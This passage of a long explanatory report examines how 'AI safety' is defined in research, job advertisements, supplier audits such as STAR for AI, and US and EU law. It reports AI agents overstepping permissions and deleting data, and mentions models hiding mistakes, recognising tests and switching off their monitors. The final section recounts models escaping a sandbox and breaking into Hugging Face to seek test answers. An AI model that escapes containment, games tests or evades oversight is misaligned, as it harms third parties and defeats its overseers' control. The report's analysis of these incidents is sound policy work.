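The lost backups are poor evidence about whether severe loss of control is a real danger, since careless agents would be common whether or not it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of that danger at 10%, and thinks an accident like this would have a 90% chance of occurring if the danger were real and an 80% chance if it weren't. Seeing one should raise their estimate only to about 11%. Suppose instead that the agent had hidden the deletion from its owner, which they thought had a 30% chance of happening if the danger were real and a 5% chance if it weren't. Their estimate should then rise from 10% to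 40%.

Better evidence would therefore come from how agents respond when someone tries to stop or correct them. The forecast would look stronger if more capable agents more often hid their mistakes or worked around limits, particularly when nothing suggested they were being tested. If several generations of agents worked for long periods with broad permissions, admitted their errors and stopped when told, it would look weaker. Even then, a good record would be most informative about similar systems.

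### Whether present and future harms share remedies

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many catastrophic risks are larger versions of familiar social harms. Roytburg and Miller also see common ground in the methods of ethics and safety research. Ethics researchers want automated decisions to be transparent and safety researchers want to interpret models, so both need ways to understand what a system is doing. Both also need reliable ways for people to supervise complex systems.

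Experiments by Qu and colleagues give some support to shared remedies. Three of the products they tested let agents act fairly freely, and agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs across products and models. In the fourth, which asks before continuing, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. Permissions clearly matter a great deal, and they would restrain an agent with bad goals as well as a careless one. Training also matters, because different models within a single product differed by up to 15.9 percentage points.

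Written instructions look less dependable. On matched tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but did so 17.1% of the time without that statement. However, PocketOS lost its data even though, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), it had given its agent explicit safety rules. After an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live data in an earlier accident, the company separated test databases from live ones, improved its recovery system and began work on a mode in which the agent could only plan, Fortune (2025) reported. At least the first two of these measures don't depend on the agent following written instructions.

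It is less clear whether the remedies will keep working. Chen and colleagues found that tasks that led weaker models to cause harm did the same to stronger ones. This suggests that the problem persists in more capable models, but it doesn't show that the remedies still work on them. To find out, researchers could apply the same permission system to each new generation of models and measure whether it prevents as much harm as before. They should include agents trained to get around it, because an approval step that stops a careless agent may not stop one that can mislead the person giving approval.

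A narrow definition might also lead developers to neglect a remedy that the groups could share. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that some definitions used in safety assessments of advanced models cover only catastrophic harm and leave out lesser results of misalignment, such as psychological harm from a model that flatters its users. A developer using such a definition could find a fault that causes both kinds of harm but measure only the catastrophic kind.

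### Whether they compete for money

Roytburg and Miller report the common complaint that worry about future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from work on present harms. They don't try to settle whether this is true, and they couldn't do so with their co-authorship data, because two groups can work separately without taking anything from each other.

Whether funding one kind of AI research takes money from another depends on where the money would otherwise go. If a foundation has a fixed budget for AI research, more grants for one kind of work may well mean fewer for the other. But if a donor cares only about extinction and would otherwise have funded pandemic research, the grant takes no money from fairness researchers. It might help them if it pays for interpretability tools they can use.

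Grant records could show which case is more common. Researchers could compare how fairness grants changed at funders that began to support work on catastrophic risk and at similar funders that did not. They could also ask applicants what they would have worked on without the grant, since a field can lose people without losing money. They would need to measure attention separately, for example by counting who testifies at public hearings on AI and recording what they talk about.

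## What employers and buyers can learn from a safety credential

Employers have to choose whom to hire, and buyers have to choose AI suppliers, even though researchers haven't agreed on what "AI safety" means. Both may rely on a credential, such as a certificate, a badge or an audit report. A credential helps only if earning it depends on what they care about. Earning most credentials depends on knowledge of security and governance, or on how well a company runs its processes, so they are much weaker evidence of what a model will do.

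### Five safety jobs

The word "safety" in a job advertisement reveals little about the work, as five recent examples show. Deutsche Bank's *Head of AI Safety* (2026) is for someone to run the bank's process for approving uses of AI. Roblox's *Safety Threat Investigator, Safety Investigations* is a job at a gaming platform, and Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) is on an AI developer's abuse team. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) is on an alignment team. The fifth, AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, has no "safety" in the title, but the British government institute wants expertise in "technical AI safety".

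| Employer | Main task | Experience wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank | Set up standard checks for the bank's AI projects and shorten the time it takes to approve them | Technology governance and risk management in regulated finance |
| Roblox | Investigate child exploitation, violent extremism, organised fraud and hijacked accounts | At least four years of sensitive investigations, plus data analysis |
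| Anthropic | Run the review of child abuse material that people make with the company's products | Trust and safety, content moderation or policy enforcement, with exposure to child protection |
| Google DeepMind | Research alignment and interpretability, and build controls for agents | Three years in software or machine learning, and work with research teams |
| AI Security Institute | Study how models recognise tests or hide their reasoning, and find ways to detect it | Hands-on work with language models and a record of good research or engineering |

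The type of employer is a poor guide to the work involved. Roblox's investigator and Anthropic's analyst have a lot in common, and both make reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for missing and exploited children. Either could probably learn the other's job in a few months, but could not easily move to the DeepMind team, which aims to reduce "existential and catastrophic risk".

Deutsche Bank wants its head of AI safety to replace manual reviews with automated controls so that projects get approved faster. This can help safety, because staff may be tempted to avoid a slow approval process altogether. But the job advertisement doesn't cover models that pursue the wrong goals, so the title could mislead an alignment researcher.

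Similar jobs can also have different titles. Citi's *Head of Responsible AI* (2026) covers evaluation, guardrails and governance for AI systems, much like the Deutsche Bank role, but a search for "AI safety" jobs could miss it. The recruitment agency Randstad advertised for someone to build a "Safety & Trust" engine for a financial firm's AI agents, which run on Amazon's Bedrock service. This job best fits Amazon's developer exam because its duties include managing Bedrock's guardrails.

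Trust and safety work overlaps in places with alignment research. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* vacancy, in the company's trust and safety department, is for someone to build systems that prevent misuse and detect "unwanted model behaviors". Detecting those behaviors is close to what alignment researchers do when they monitor agents.

### How many such jobs there are

Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched advertisements in 22 countries for terms such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety". By 2025 an average of 0.9% of AI-related advertisements used at least one of them, up from almost none in 2019. The US share was 1%, with legal jobs highest at 3.5%, followed by banking and research at 2.3% each. Employers advertising tech jobs generally wrote about AI without using these terms.

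*AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) reports a share about ten times as high. The study covers more than four million US advertisements for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023. Employers asked for ethics or governance skills in about 6% of the advertisements in 2018 and about 10% in 2023.

Most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the search terms. Hiring Lab searched for names of the field, while Wiese and colleagues searched for skills. Their themes included privacy, compliance and risk management, which banks already needed long before they used chatbots, and finance and insurance had the highest share of these jobs. Neither study counts "AI safety" separately, so neither can show how many employers use the phrase or what they mean by it.

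Explicit mentions are rare across the job market. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* reports that 2.6% of US job advertisements required AI skills in 2025. If 1% of those used one of Hiring Lab's terms, they would make up about one in 3,800 of all US job advertisements. This estimate is rough because the two companies define AI jobs differently.

The alignment field is small even compared with that. By rough counts, about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety research in 2025, and another 500 or so worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. These counts go by organisation, so they miss many university researchers and Chinese groups, and they include some people who work on security or misuse. But US employers alone advertise for more than 100,000 people a year with AI ethics or governance skills, according to Wiese and colleagues. Advertisements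 aren't a count of staff, but the gap is so large that most people in jobs of this kind can't be alignment researchers.

### Whether a certificate helps

None of the five employers asks for a certificate in AI safety. Certificates matter more in jobs tied to one company's cloud. For instance, a job advertisement for an engineer to run models on Microsoft's Azure lists Microsoft's certificate for AI engineers as preferred but not required.

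Some evidence suggests that AI certificates in general help people get interviews. In *Certified for Success* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute describes its experiment with 1,600 recruiters and human resources staff in the US, the UK and Germany. Candidates with AI skills were more likely to be invited to interview, and those with certified skills were more likely still. In some cases a certificate also helped make up for less formal education.

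An experiment with real vacancies gave weaker results. Researchers sent CVs to 1,185 entry-level vacancies in the UK, varying at random whether the CV included AI skills, and found no evidence that listing the skills led to more interviews. Employers with more specialised roles did seem to value them. Both experiments tested AI skills in general, so they don't show what a safety certificate is worth.

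A certificate's value to an employer depends on how much more likely capable applicants are to hold one than other applicants. Suppose 100 people apply for a job setting up guardrails, and 40 of them could do it well. If 80% of those 40 and 30% of the other 60 hold a certificate, then 50 applicants have one, and 32 of those 50 could do the job well. An applicant with a certificate therefore has a 64% chance of being capable, compared with 40% for the whole pool, which is useful for deciding whom to interview.

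Suppose instead that the job is to find out why an agent cheats on its tests, and that ten of the 100 applicants could do it. If the exam doesn't cover this, those ten are probably about as likely as anyone else to hold the certificate. An applicant who holds it would then still have only about a 10% chance of being able to do the job. The certificate might reassure the employer anyway, particularly if it has "safety" in its name.

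On its badge page for the *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*, the Cloud Security Alliance credits holders with "advanced knowledge and applied skills in AI safety, security, and governance", but gives the badge's level as "Foundational". Holders only have to pass a multiple-choice exam, yet the eight skills listed on the page include "Responsible AI strategy leadership". A good score could show that someone understands the principles of leading a strategy, but it is weak evidence that they can lead one.

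An employer could learn more from a short exercise in which a candidate reads the record of an accident like the deleted backups, then explains what to do first and what to change. The answer would show which kind of specialist had applied.

### Whether platform safety staff moved to AI

People in trust and safety sometimes say that AI teams have taken their budgets. ActiveFence, which sells safety services to both groups, describes a customer at a large multinational who set aside money for generative AI safety in early 2023. She then found that her company had given the job to a new responsible AI department. ActiveFence writes that the same happened to many other trust and safety leaders at big tech companies.

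These stories are a reason to look for data, but they can't show how common the change was. ActiveFence doesn't name the companies, and the article urges trust and safety staff to get involved in AI projects, which might bring ActiveFence more business. The article also includes a counterexample, a large platform that was setting up a team within trust and safety to test all the company's AI products.

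The job advertisements show that AI developers want people with this background. Anthropic requires experience in trust and safety, moderation or policy enforcement for its child safety post. OpenAI has looked for analysts with expertise in areas such as content moderation and fraud prevention. But vacancies at AI companies don't show whether the platforms lost anyone. Researchers would need career histories, or staff numbers for each department before and after 2023, to find out, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

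Nobody seems to have measured how often employers hire the wrong kind of safety specialist. Such mistakes may be rare at organisations that already employ specialists. The AI Security Institute's selection process can have six stages, including a technical assessment and a research interview, so someone who misunderstood the job would be unlikely to get through. The risk is greater at a company hiring its first safety person, because its interviewers may not know which questions to ask.

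A story from ActiveFence suggests what such a mistake might look like. A company asked its trust and safety team for advice on the safety of a new model. The team members were experienced professionals in a different kind of safety, but they didn't know the basics of this subject, and they bought services and agreed to projects that they didn't fully understand. They also kept the suppliers away from the company's own AI safety team for fear of losing the work, which they eventually lost anyway.

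### How a buyer checks a supplier

A company that wants to check a software supplier usually starts with a questionnaire. It might ask who can read customers' data, how quickly the supplier fixes security faults and what happens if a data centre burns down. Other customers ask much the same questions, so a popular supplier has to answer them repeatedly.

The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry is meant to save this effort. A supplier completes a standard questionnaire once and publishes the answers for all buyers to read. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* reports more than 3,400 assessments in the registry. Most of them presumably cover ordinary cloud services, because the AI part is new.

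In July 2025 the Alliance released a version for AI, the AI Controls Matrix. Its "controls" are safeguards that an auditor can check, such as a rule that two people must approve any change to a live system. A supplier can have hundreds of these even if no one controls the AI system in the sense that alignment researchers mean.

*A Look at the New AI Control Frameworks from NIST and CSA* (Huang, 2025) describes 243 controls in 18 areas. Some areas are traditional, such as managing who has access to what, and others are specific to AI, such as model security and monitoring for bias. Ken Huang co-chaired the group that developed the controls, so this is an insider's account. The threats he lists include poisoned training data, stolen models and "loss of governance or compliance". That last phrase seems to refer to a company failing to meet its own rules or the law, rather than to loss of control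 over an AI system.

Suppliers use the matrix in a programme called STAR for AI, which offers different levels of assurance. Assurance is evidence, often from an outside auditor, that an organisation's safeguards exist and work. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out the options:

- **Level 1, self-assessment.** The supplier fills in the questionnaire and publishes it. No outside auditor checks the answers.
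- **Level 1 with a "Valid-AI-ted" badge.** Software scores the answers, still without an outside audit.
- **Level 2.** An outside assessor is involved, usually by extending an audit that the supplier already has.

Level 2 can build on any of three established audits. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. ISO/IEC 42001 is a newer standard that covers how an organisation sets up, runs and improves its processes for using AI responsibly. SOC 2 is an American report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's safeguards, chiefly for security. It can also cover service availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy.

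None of these three was designed to measure how a model behaves. Schellman, an audit firm that sells this kind of work, says that ISO/IEC 42001 sets high-level requirements for what an organisation should have in place, and that the matrix adds specific controls. A bank and a game studio could both hold the certificate while using completely different models. Coalfire, another audit firm that sells this work, says that STAR adds AI criteria to those of SOC 2, which gives the buyer more information about how the supplier governs its AI systems.

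Two suppliers with a Level 2 badge may have passed different checks. When the Cloud Security Alliance launched Level 2 in November 2025, a supplier needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a score from the software, according to the Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025). An outside auditor had therefore checked how the supplier managed AI, but software had assessed the answers about specific controls. In March 2026, the Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) added those controls to the audit. According to the Alliance's guidance, auditors now also have a scale for scoring how well a supplier implements and manages them. A buyer should therefore ask when the supplier earned its badge and by which route.

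Buyers also need to read the answers carefully. At the launch of Level 2, the Alliance allowed a supplier to answer "YES" for a control with minor gaps, as long as it recorded the gaps, a plan to fix them and a target date. This is sensible, because few companies have everything in order and a strict rule might encourage them to hide problems, but a buyer who only counts the "YES" answers will miss the gaps.

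### "Is this agent safe?"

Suppose the shop from earlier sections decides to buy its refund agent instead of building one. The owner asks the supplier whether the agent is safe, and the supplier sends a folder of documents. They might answer the question like this:

| Document | What it supports | What the owner still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Staff certificates in AI safety | Some employees passed an exam | Whether those employees worked on this agent |
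| Self-assessment | The supplier has stated publicly which safeguards it has | Whether the statements are true |
| Automated badge | The written answers scored well | Whether the safeguards work as described |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An auditor found a working system for managing AI | How often the agent makes a wrong refund |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm examined safeguards for customers' data and the service | Whether the agent uses its permitted access sensibly |
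| STAR for AI Level 2 | An outside assessor was involved, and the supplier answered detailed questions about AI | Whether the agent does what this shop wants |

A good audit can miss an incorrect refund. An auditor checking access might confirm that only approved programs can use the payment tool, then sample the records and find no exceptions. But the refund agent is an approved program, so it has valid permission even when it pays the wrong person, and the record looks the same as one for a correct payment.

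The documents may not cover all the companies involved, either. Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* lists five parties that can own a control in the matrix: the cloud provider, the model provider, the provider that connects the parts, the application provider and the customer. The shop's supplier is probably the application provider and may have rented the model from somebody else. A certificate for the supplier's processes would show little about how another company trained the model. The shop will own some controls itself, and it might be the only party that can limit how much the agent pays out.

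Buyers have to read registry entries carefully. One entry is for Sierra, which sells AI agents that talk to companies' customers. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Conversational AI* (2025) shows Sierra's product as listed since April 2025, three months before the AI matrix came out. The listing includes a Level 1 self-assessment based on the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services, which is useful evidence about the service that runs the agent. But a shop owner who saw "Conversational AI" next to "STAR Level 1" could easily think that somebody had assessed the agent's conversations. Sierra has also submitted to the AI programme, according to Security Boulevard.

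The Alliance accepts that the matrix has gaps. Security Boulevard reports that the matrix doesn't yet fully address autonomous behaviour or loss of human oversight, and that the Alliance is preparing an annex on catastrophic risks. The registry has few of the companies that specialise in securing agents. Joining is voluntary, so a supplier's absence doesn't show that its product is unsafe, but it leaves the buyer with less to compare.

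These documents are still worth having. A customer-service agent handles names, addresses and payment details, and a leak could do the shop more damage than a few wrong refunds. A supplier that has passed an audit has at least named the people responsible for its AI and written down how it handles incidents. It is also more likely to notice and fix faults than a supplier that has never thought about them. A small shop can't inspect a supplier's data centre, so an outside audit is probably the best evidence it can get on these subjects.

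Somebody has to test the agent on refunds to find out how it behaves. The supplier could run 300 of the shop's past requests through it, including some fraudulent ones, and compare its decisions with the right answers. If the agent made no mistakes, its true error rate would probably be below 1%, because an agent that was wrong 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right.

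That may not be good enough if the shop handles 20,000 requests a year, because an error rate of just under 1% would still mean almost 200 wrong decisions. The supplier would need about 3,000 test cases without a mistake to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble future requests and that the agent doesn't behave differently because it recognises a test.

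The owner could then ask about things that no test score covers:

- What is the most that the agent can pay out before a person has to approve it?
- Who can stop the agent, and how long does that take?
- Will the supplier repeat the tests when it changes the model or its instructions?
- What has gone wrong for other customers?

The first two answers matter even if the tests go well. If the payment tool limits each refund to the purchase price and the average purchase is £40, 200 wrong refunds would cost about £8,000. The shop can decide whether that is acceptable. Without a limit, one mistake could cost more than £8,000.

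A supplier may not be able to run thousands of tailored tests for every small customer, but it could test the agent on a few typical shops and publish the results, along with the permissions the agent had. Buyers would have to judge how closely their own shop resembles the examples, but they would still learn much more from the results than from a certificate for the supplier's management.

### The US government as a buyer

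The US government buys on a much larger scale and can set its own conditions. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda to federal agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, a category that depends mainly on how an agency uses the system. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, access to government services, or health and safety.

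For high-impact uses, agencies have to test the system before they deploy it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards and train its operators. They also have to provide human oversight and a way for people to appeal. M-25-22 puts these requirements into contracts, so that suppliers give agencies what they need to comply. An agent that decides who receives a benefit would probably count as high-impact, while one that reorders office paper probably would not.

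"Safety" has a narrow role in these rules. It is one of the interests that can make a use of AI high-impact, and it mostly means protecting people from physical harm. Other requirements have little to do with any meaning of AI safety that professionals use. For example, a July 2025 executive order told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

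The approach is close to that of safety engineers, who want to know how a system will be used before they judge it. A test before deployment and regular monitoring could catch an agent that makes too many mistakes, but the approach has a weakness that engineers would recognise. The memoranda don't specifically call for checking whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, so an agency that wanted to know would have to add that check itself.

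Security requirements for federal systems come from a separate catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Huang describes a 2025 NIST plan to adapt that catalogue for AI, with separate versions for uses including generative AI, single agents and groups of agents. The plan aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems and their data. An agent could meet all three of these security goals and still make poor decisions.

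### Who the word misleads

It is plausible that the shared word "safety" misleads boards and small buyers but does little harm among specialists, who look at the details. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, though the available evidence supports part of it.

Specialists have plenty of information to work with in their own field. An applicant can tell from the first paragraph of the DeepMind advertisement that the job isn't content moderation. A security team that reads a STAR for AI entry will know what an audit control is. The Alliance describes the programme as one for AI security and governance, so the word "safety" is hardly to blame if a buyer misreads an entry. Microsoft didn't call its product "safe" when it earned a Level 2 listing either. Om_Vaiti (2025), in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*, presented the listing on a company blog as a milestone in "responsible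 AI".

If ActiveFence's story about the trust and safety team is typical, expertise in a neighbouring field offers much less protection. People who have worked in "safety" for ten years may be less inclined to ask what the word means than someone new to the subject. Dividing people into specialists and everyone else is therefore too simple, because a specialist in one kind of safety can be a beginner in another.

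The concern that the word "safety" misleads buyers is reasonable for boards and small buyers, but it depends on how they get their information. A director may see only one line in a summary, and a shop owner may have no one to ask what ISO/IEC 42001 covers. Researchers could test how much the word matters by showing small-business owners and professional buyers the same description of an AI agent that handles refunds. Half of each group would see a badge that reads "AI safety certified", and the other half would see "AI security certified". The researchers would then ask participants whether anyone had tested the agent's refund decisions. If the concern is right, the wording should change the owners' answers more than the professionals'.

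The experiment might also show that the word "certified" causes most of the misunderstanding, because people may assume that a certificate covers whatever worries them most. If so, replacing "safety" with "security" would help only a little. A purchasing team that reports to a board could avoid these words and write, "An auditor has checked how the supplier protects our data, but nobody has yet tested whether the agent pays the right people."

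## What laws and official bodies count as safety

Companies that have to obey a law, and the officials who enforce it, need a definition they can look up. Lawmakers have mostly defined particular harms or events and attached duties to those, relying little on the word "safety" itself. Official documents also treat the same risk differently. The EU's code for the most advanced models defines loss of control, California's law mentions it without defining it, and the main American framework leaves it off its list of risks for generative AI.

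### The American framework

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists "safe" as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Drawing on an international technical standard, NIST says a system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions".

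Security, privacy and fairness are separate characteristics, so a lender whose model discriminates has a fairness problem, and a hospital whose chatbot leaks records has a privacy problem. The deleted backups would probably be a safety problem if a company's data counts as its property.

This definition is close to what safety engineers mean by the word, and NIST advises developers to draw on safety practice in transport and healthcare. The definition also has the usual difficulty with general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. NIST treats control as a means to safety. It recommends being able to shut down, modify or intervene in a system that departs from its intended function, but doesn't discuss what to do if the system resists.

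In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI with 12 categories of risk. They include help with chemical and biological weapons, false statements, hateful content, privacy, bias, environmental damage and intellectual property. Loss of control isn't among them. The nearest category, "human-AI configuration", covers people trusting a system too much or becoming attached to it. NIST limited the profile to risks that already had evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That choice was defensible in 2024, but the incidents of 2026 have weakened the case for it. In a table comparing frameworks, Stamos marks NIST's coverage of existential risk as "indirect", which seems fair.

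The framework is still voluntary in December 2026, and NIST is revising it. In July 2025 the White House asked NIST to remove its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those changes would not add any mention of loss of control.

### Two meanings in EU law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly uses "safety" as product regulators do. It defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. An example would be software that stops a lift from moving while its doors are open. If the product already needs an outside safety check, the Act treats the AI component as high-risk, and its maker must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. A program that screens job applicants can also be high-risk, but mainly because it threatens people's rights.

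The EU AI Act uses a different term, "systemic risk", for the most capable general-purpose models. The term covers large-scale harm from what these models can do, whether to safety, public health, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The details are in a code of practice, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission and drafted by independent experts, requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment, deception, self-replication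 and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes.

Suppose a developer notices that a new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. A signatory would have to take these steps:

1. Identify how this could lead to a loss of control.
2. Estimate how likely and how severe that would be. The tests have to minimise the chance that the model deceives the testers, for instance by deliberately doing badly.
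3. Compare the result with the limits in the developer's own safety framework.
4. If the risk is above those limits, hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

This is a serious treatment of the alignment problem, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The developer has to justify that decision to the European AI Office, which supervises these models.

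The chapter also separates safety measures, which limit what a model does, from security measures, which protect its weights from theft and unauthorised release. The chapter's definition of exfiltration covers a model copying its own weights out of storage as well as a thief taking them, so a model could breach security without any human attacker.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and its timetable allowed the Commission to start enforcing them a year later. Most leading Western developers signed the code, though Meta refused. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk rules, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed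 postponing them to December 2027 or, for AI built into products, August 2028.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and imposes the heaviest duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. AGORA's archive of AI laws reproduces the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

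Most of those duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. This has to happen in a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
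- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The third item describes loss of control without using the term, but it covers only harm on a huge scale. A model that escaped its developer's control and could do at most $900 million of damage, without injuring anyone, would not pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

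Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law's definition of that term relies partly on the phrase "loss of control", which the law doesn't define.

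New York's RAISE Act was initially vaguer than California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power, revenue and catastrophic harm.

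*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by another law firm, Wiley, describes the remaining differences. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new state office can write further rules. The definition Wiley quotes is circular, because it counts evading control as a catastrophic risk only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

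New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has passed a similar law. Both laws, and California's, could face federal opposition. Wiley sees a tension between state laws like New York's and the Trump administration's push for a single federal approach. Moses (2026) writes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

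### A chatbot law that a filter could mostly satisfy

California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). One of them, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 to companion chatbots, which people use for company and conversation. Bots used only for customer service are exempt.

The operator of a companion chatbot must maintain a procedure that prevents the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refers users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise. Children get extra protection, including a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexual content. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

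An operator could probably meet the self-harm duty with guardrails like those cloud vendors sell. One classifier would check the user's messages for signs of suicidal thoughts and trigger a reply with a hotline number. Another would block dangerous answers. The remaining duties require notices and record-keeping, but none requires the operator to find out whether the underlying model tends to encourage despairing users to harm themselves.

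A court might still find a poor filter inadequate, because the procedure has to prevent harmful content. A good filter would save some lives, and an operator can install one without retraining someone else's model. But it could miss a chatbot that spent weeks agreeing that a user's friends were worthless, if neither of them mentioned self-harm.

The EU code is harder to satisfy with filtering alone. It lists filtering as one example of a safety measure, alongside changing the model's behaviour and limiting who can use it. Filters might be enough for a risk such as weapons advice if they withstood determined attacks, but they would hardly be enough for loss of control, because a developer also has to consider whether the model could subvert its safeguards.

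### The laws compared

The four questions for comparing definitions give these answers:

| Text | Which harms count? | Who or what causes them? | At what stage does one intervene? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Danger to life, health, property or the environment | Any cause | Throughout the system's life | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| EU high-risk rules | Danger to health, safety or rights | A faulty or badly used system | Before sale and during use | Mainly the system's provider, with some duties for deployers |
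| EU code | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | People who misuse the model, or the model itself | During development, before release and afterwards | Developers that signed |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Mass casualties or damage above $1 billion | People who get help with weapons, or the model itself | Before release, during internal use and after an incident | Developers of the largest models |
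| SB 243 | Self-harm, sexual content for children, and deception about talking to a machine | The chatbot's replies | During use | The chatbot's operator |

Each profession that uses the phrase "AI safety" can find a law here that fits its meaning. SB 243 is close to trust and safety work, the EU code and SB 53 address alignment researchers' concerns, and certified developers will mostly encounter the rules for deployers and operators.

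An accident like the deleted backups would probably fall outside all the binding duties in the table. It was too small for the laws on advanced models, and the agent was neither a companion nor a safety component. The company that lost its records would have to rely on its contract or on ordinary liability law.

### The hack that California didn't have to hear about

SB 53 got its first real test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found an unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software packages, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned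 that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the test answers, and broke into its systems, though nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the incident against the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in California, New York and Illinois. An event qualifies if it fits any one of four categories:

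1. **Tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury.** Nobody was hurt.
2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.** The damage was nowhere near $1 billion.
3. **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** Again, nobody was hurt.
4. **A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** This has to happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

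Only the fourth could apply, and each part of it is open to argument. The models may have deceived OpenAI or just used every means available. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, but apparently not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to establish.

A company can easily avoid a reporting duty if the definition requires several uncertain conditions to hold at once. In an invented example, its lawyers might see a 70% chance that the behaviour was deception, an 80% chance that the test wasn't designed to elicit it, and a 20% chance that it showed a higher catastrophic risk. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold and the company has to report is about 11%.

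Commentators disagree about how clearly the incident fell outside the laws. Arnold and Llerena conclude that it "arguably" did, while AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* says without qualification that it did. The exclusion for evaluations in California's law applies only to the fourth category, and only to tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself. KQED describes it more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

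Even a mandatory report would have revealed little, because the law requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed more than that. California's attorney general sought further details by opening an investigation in September and then serving a subpoena, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

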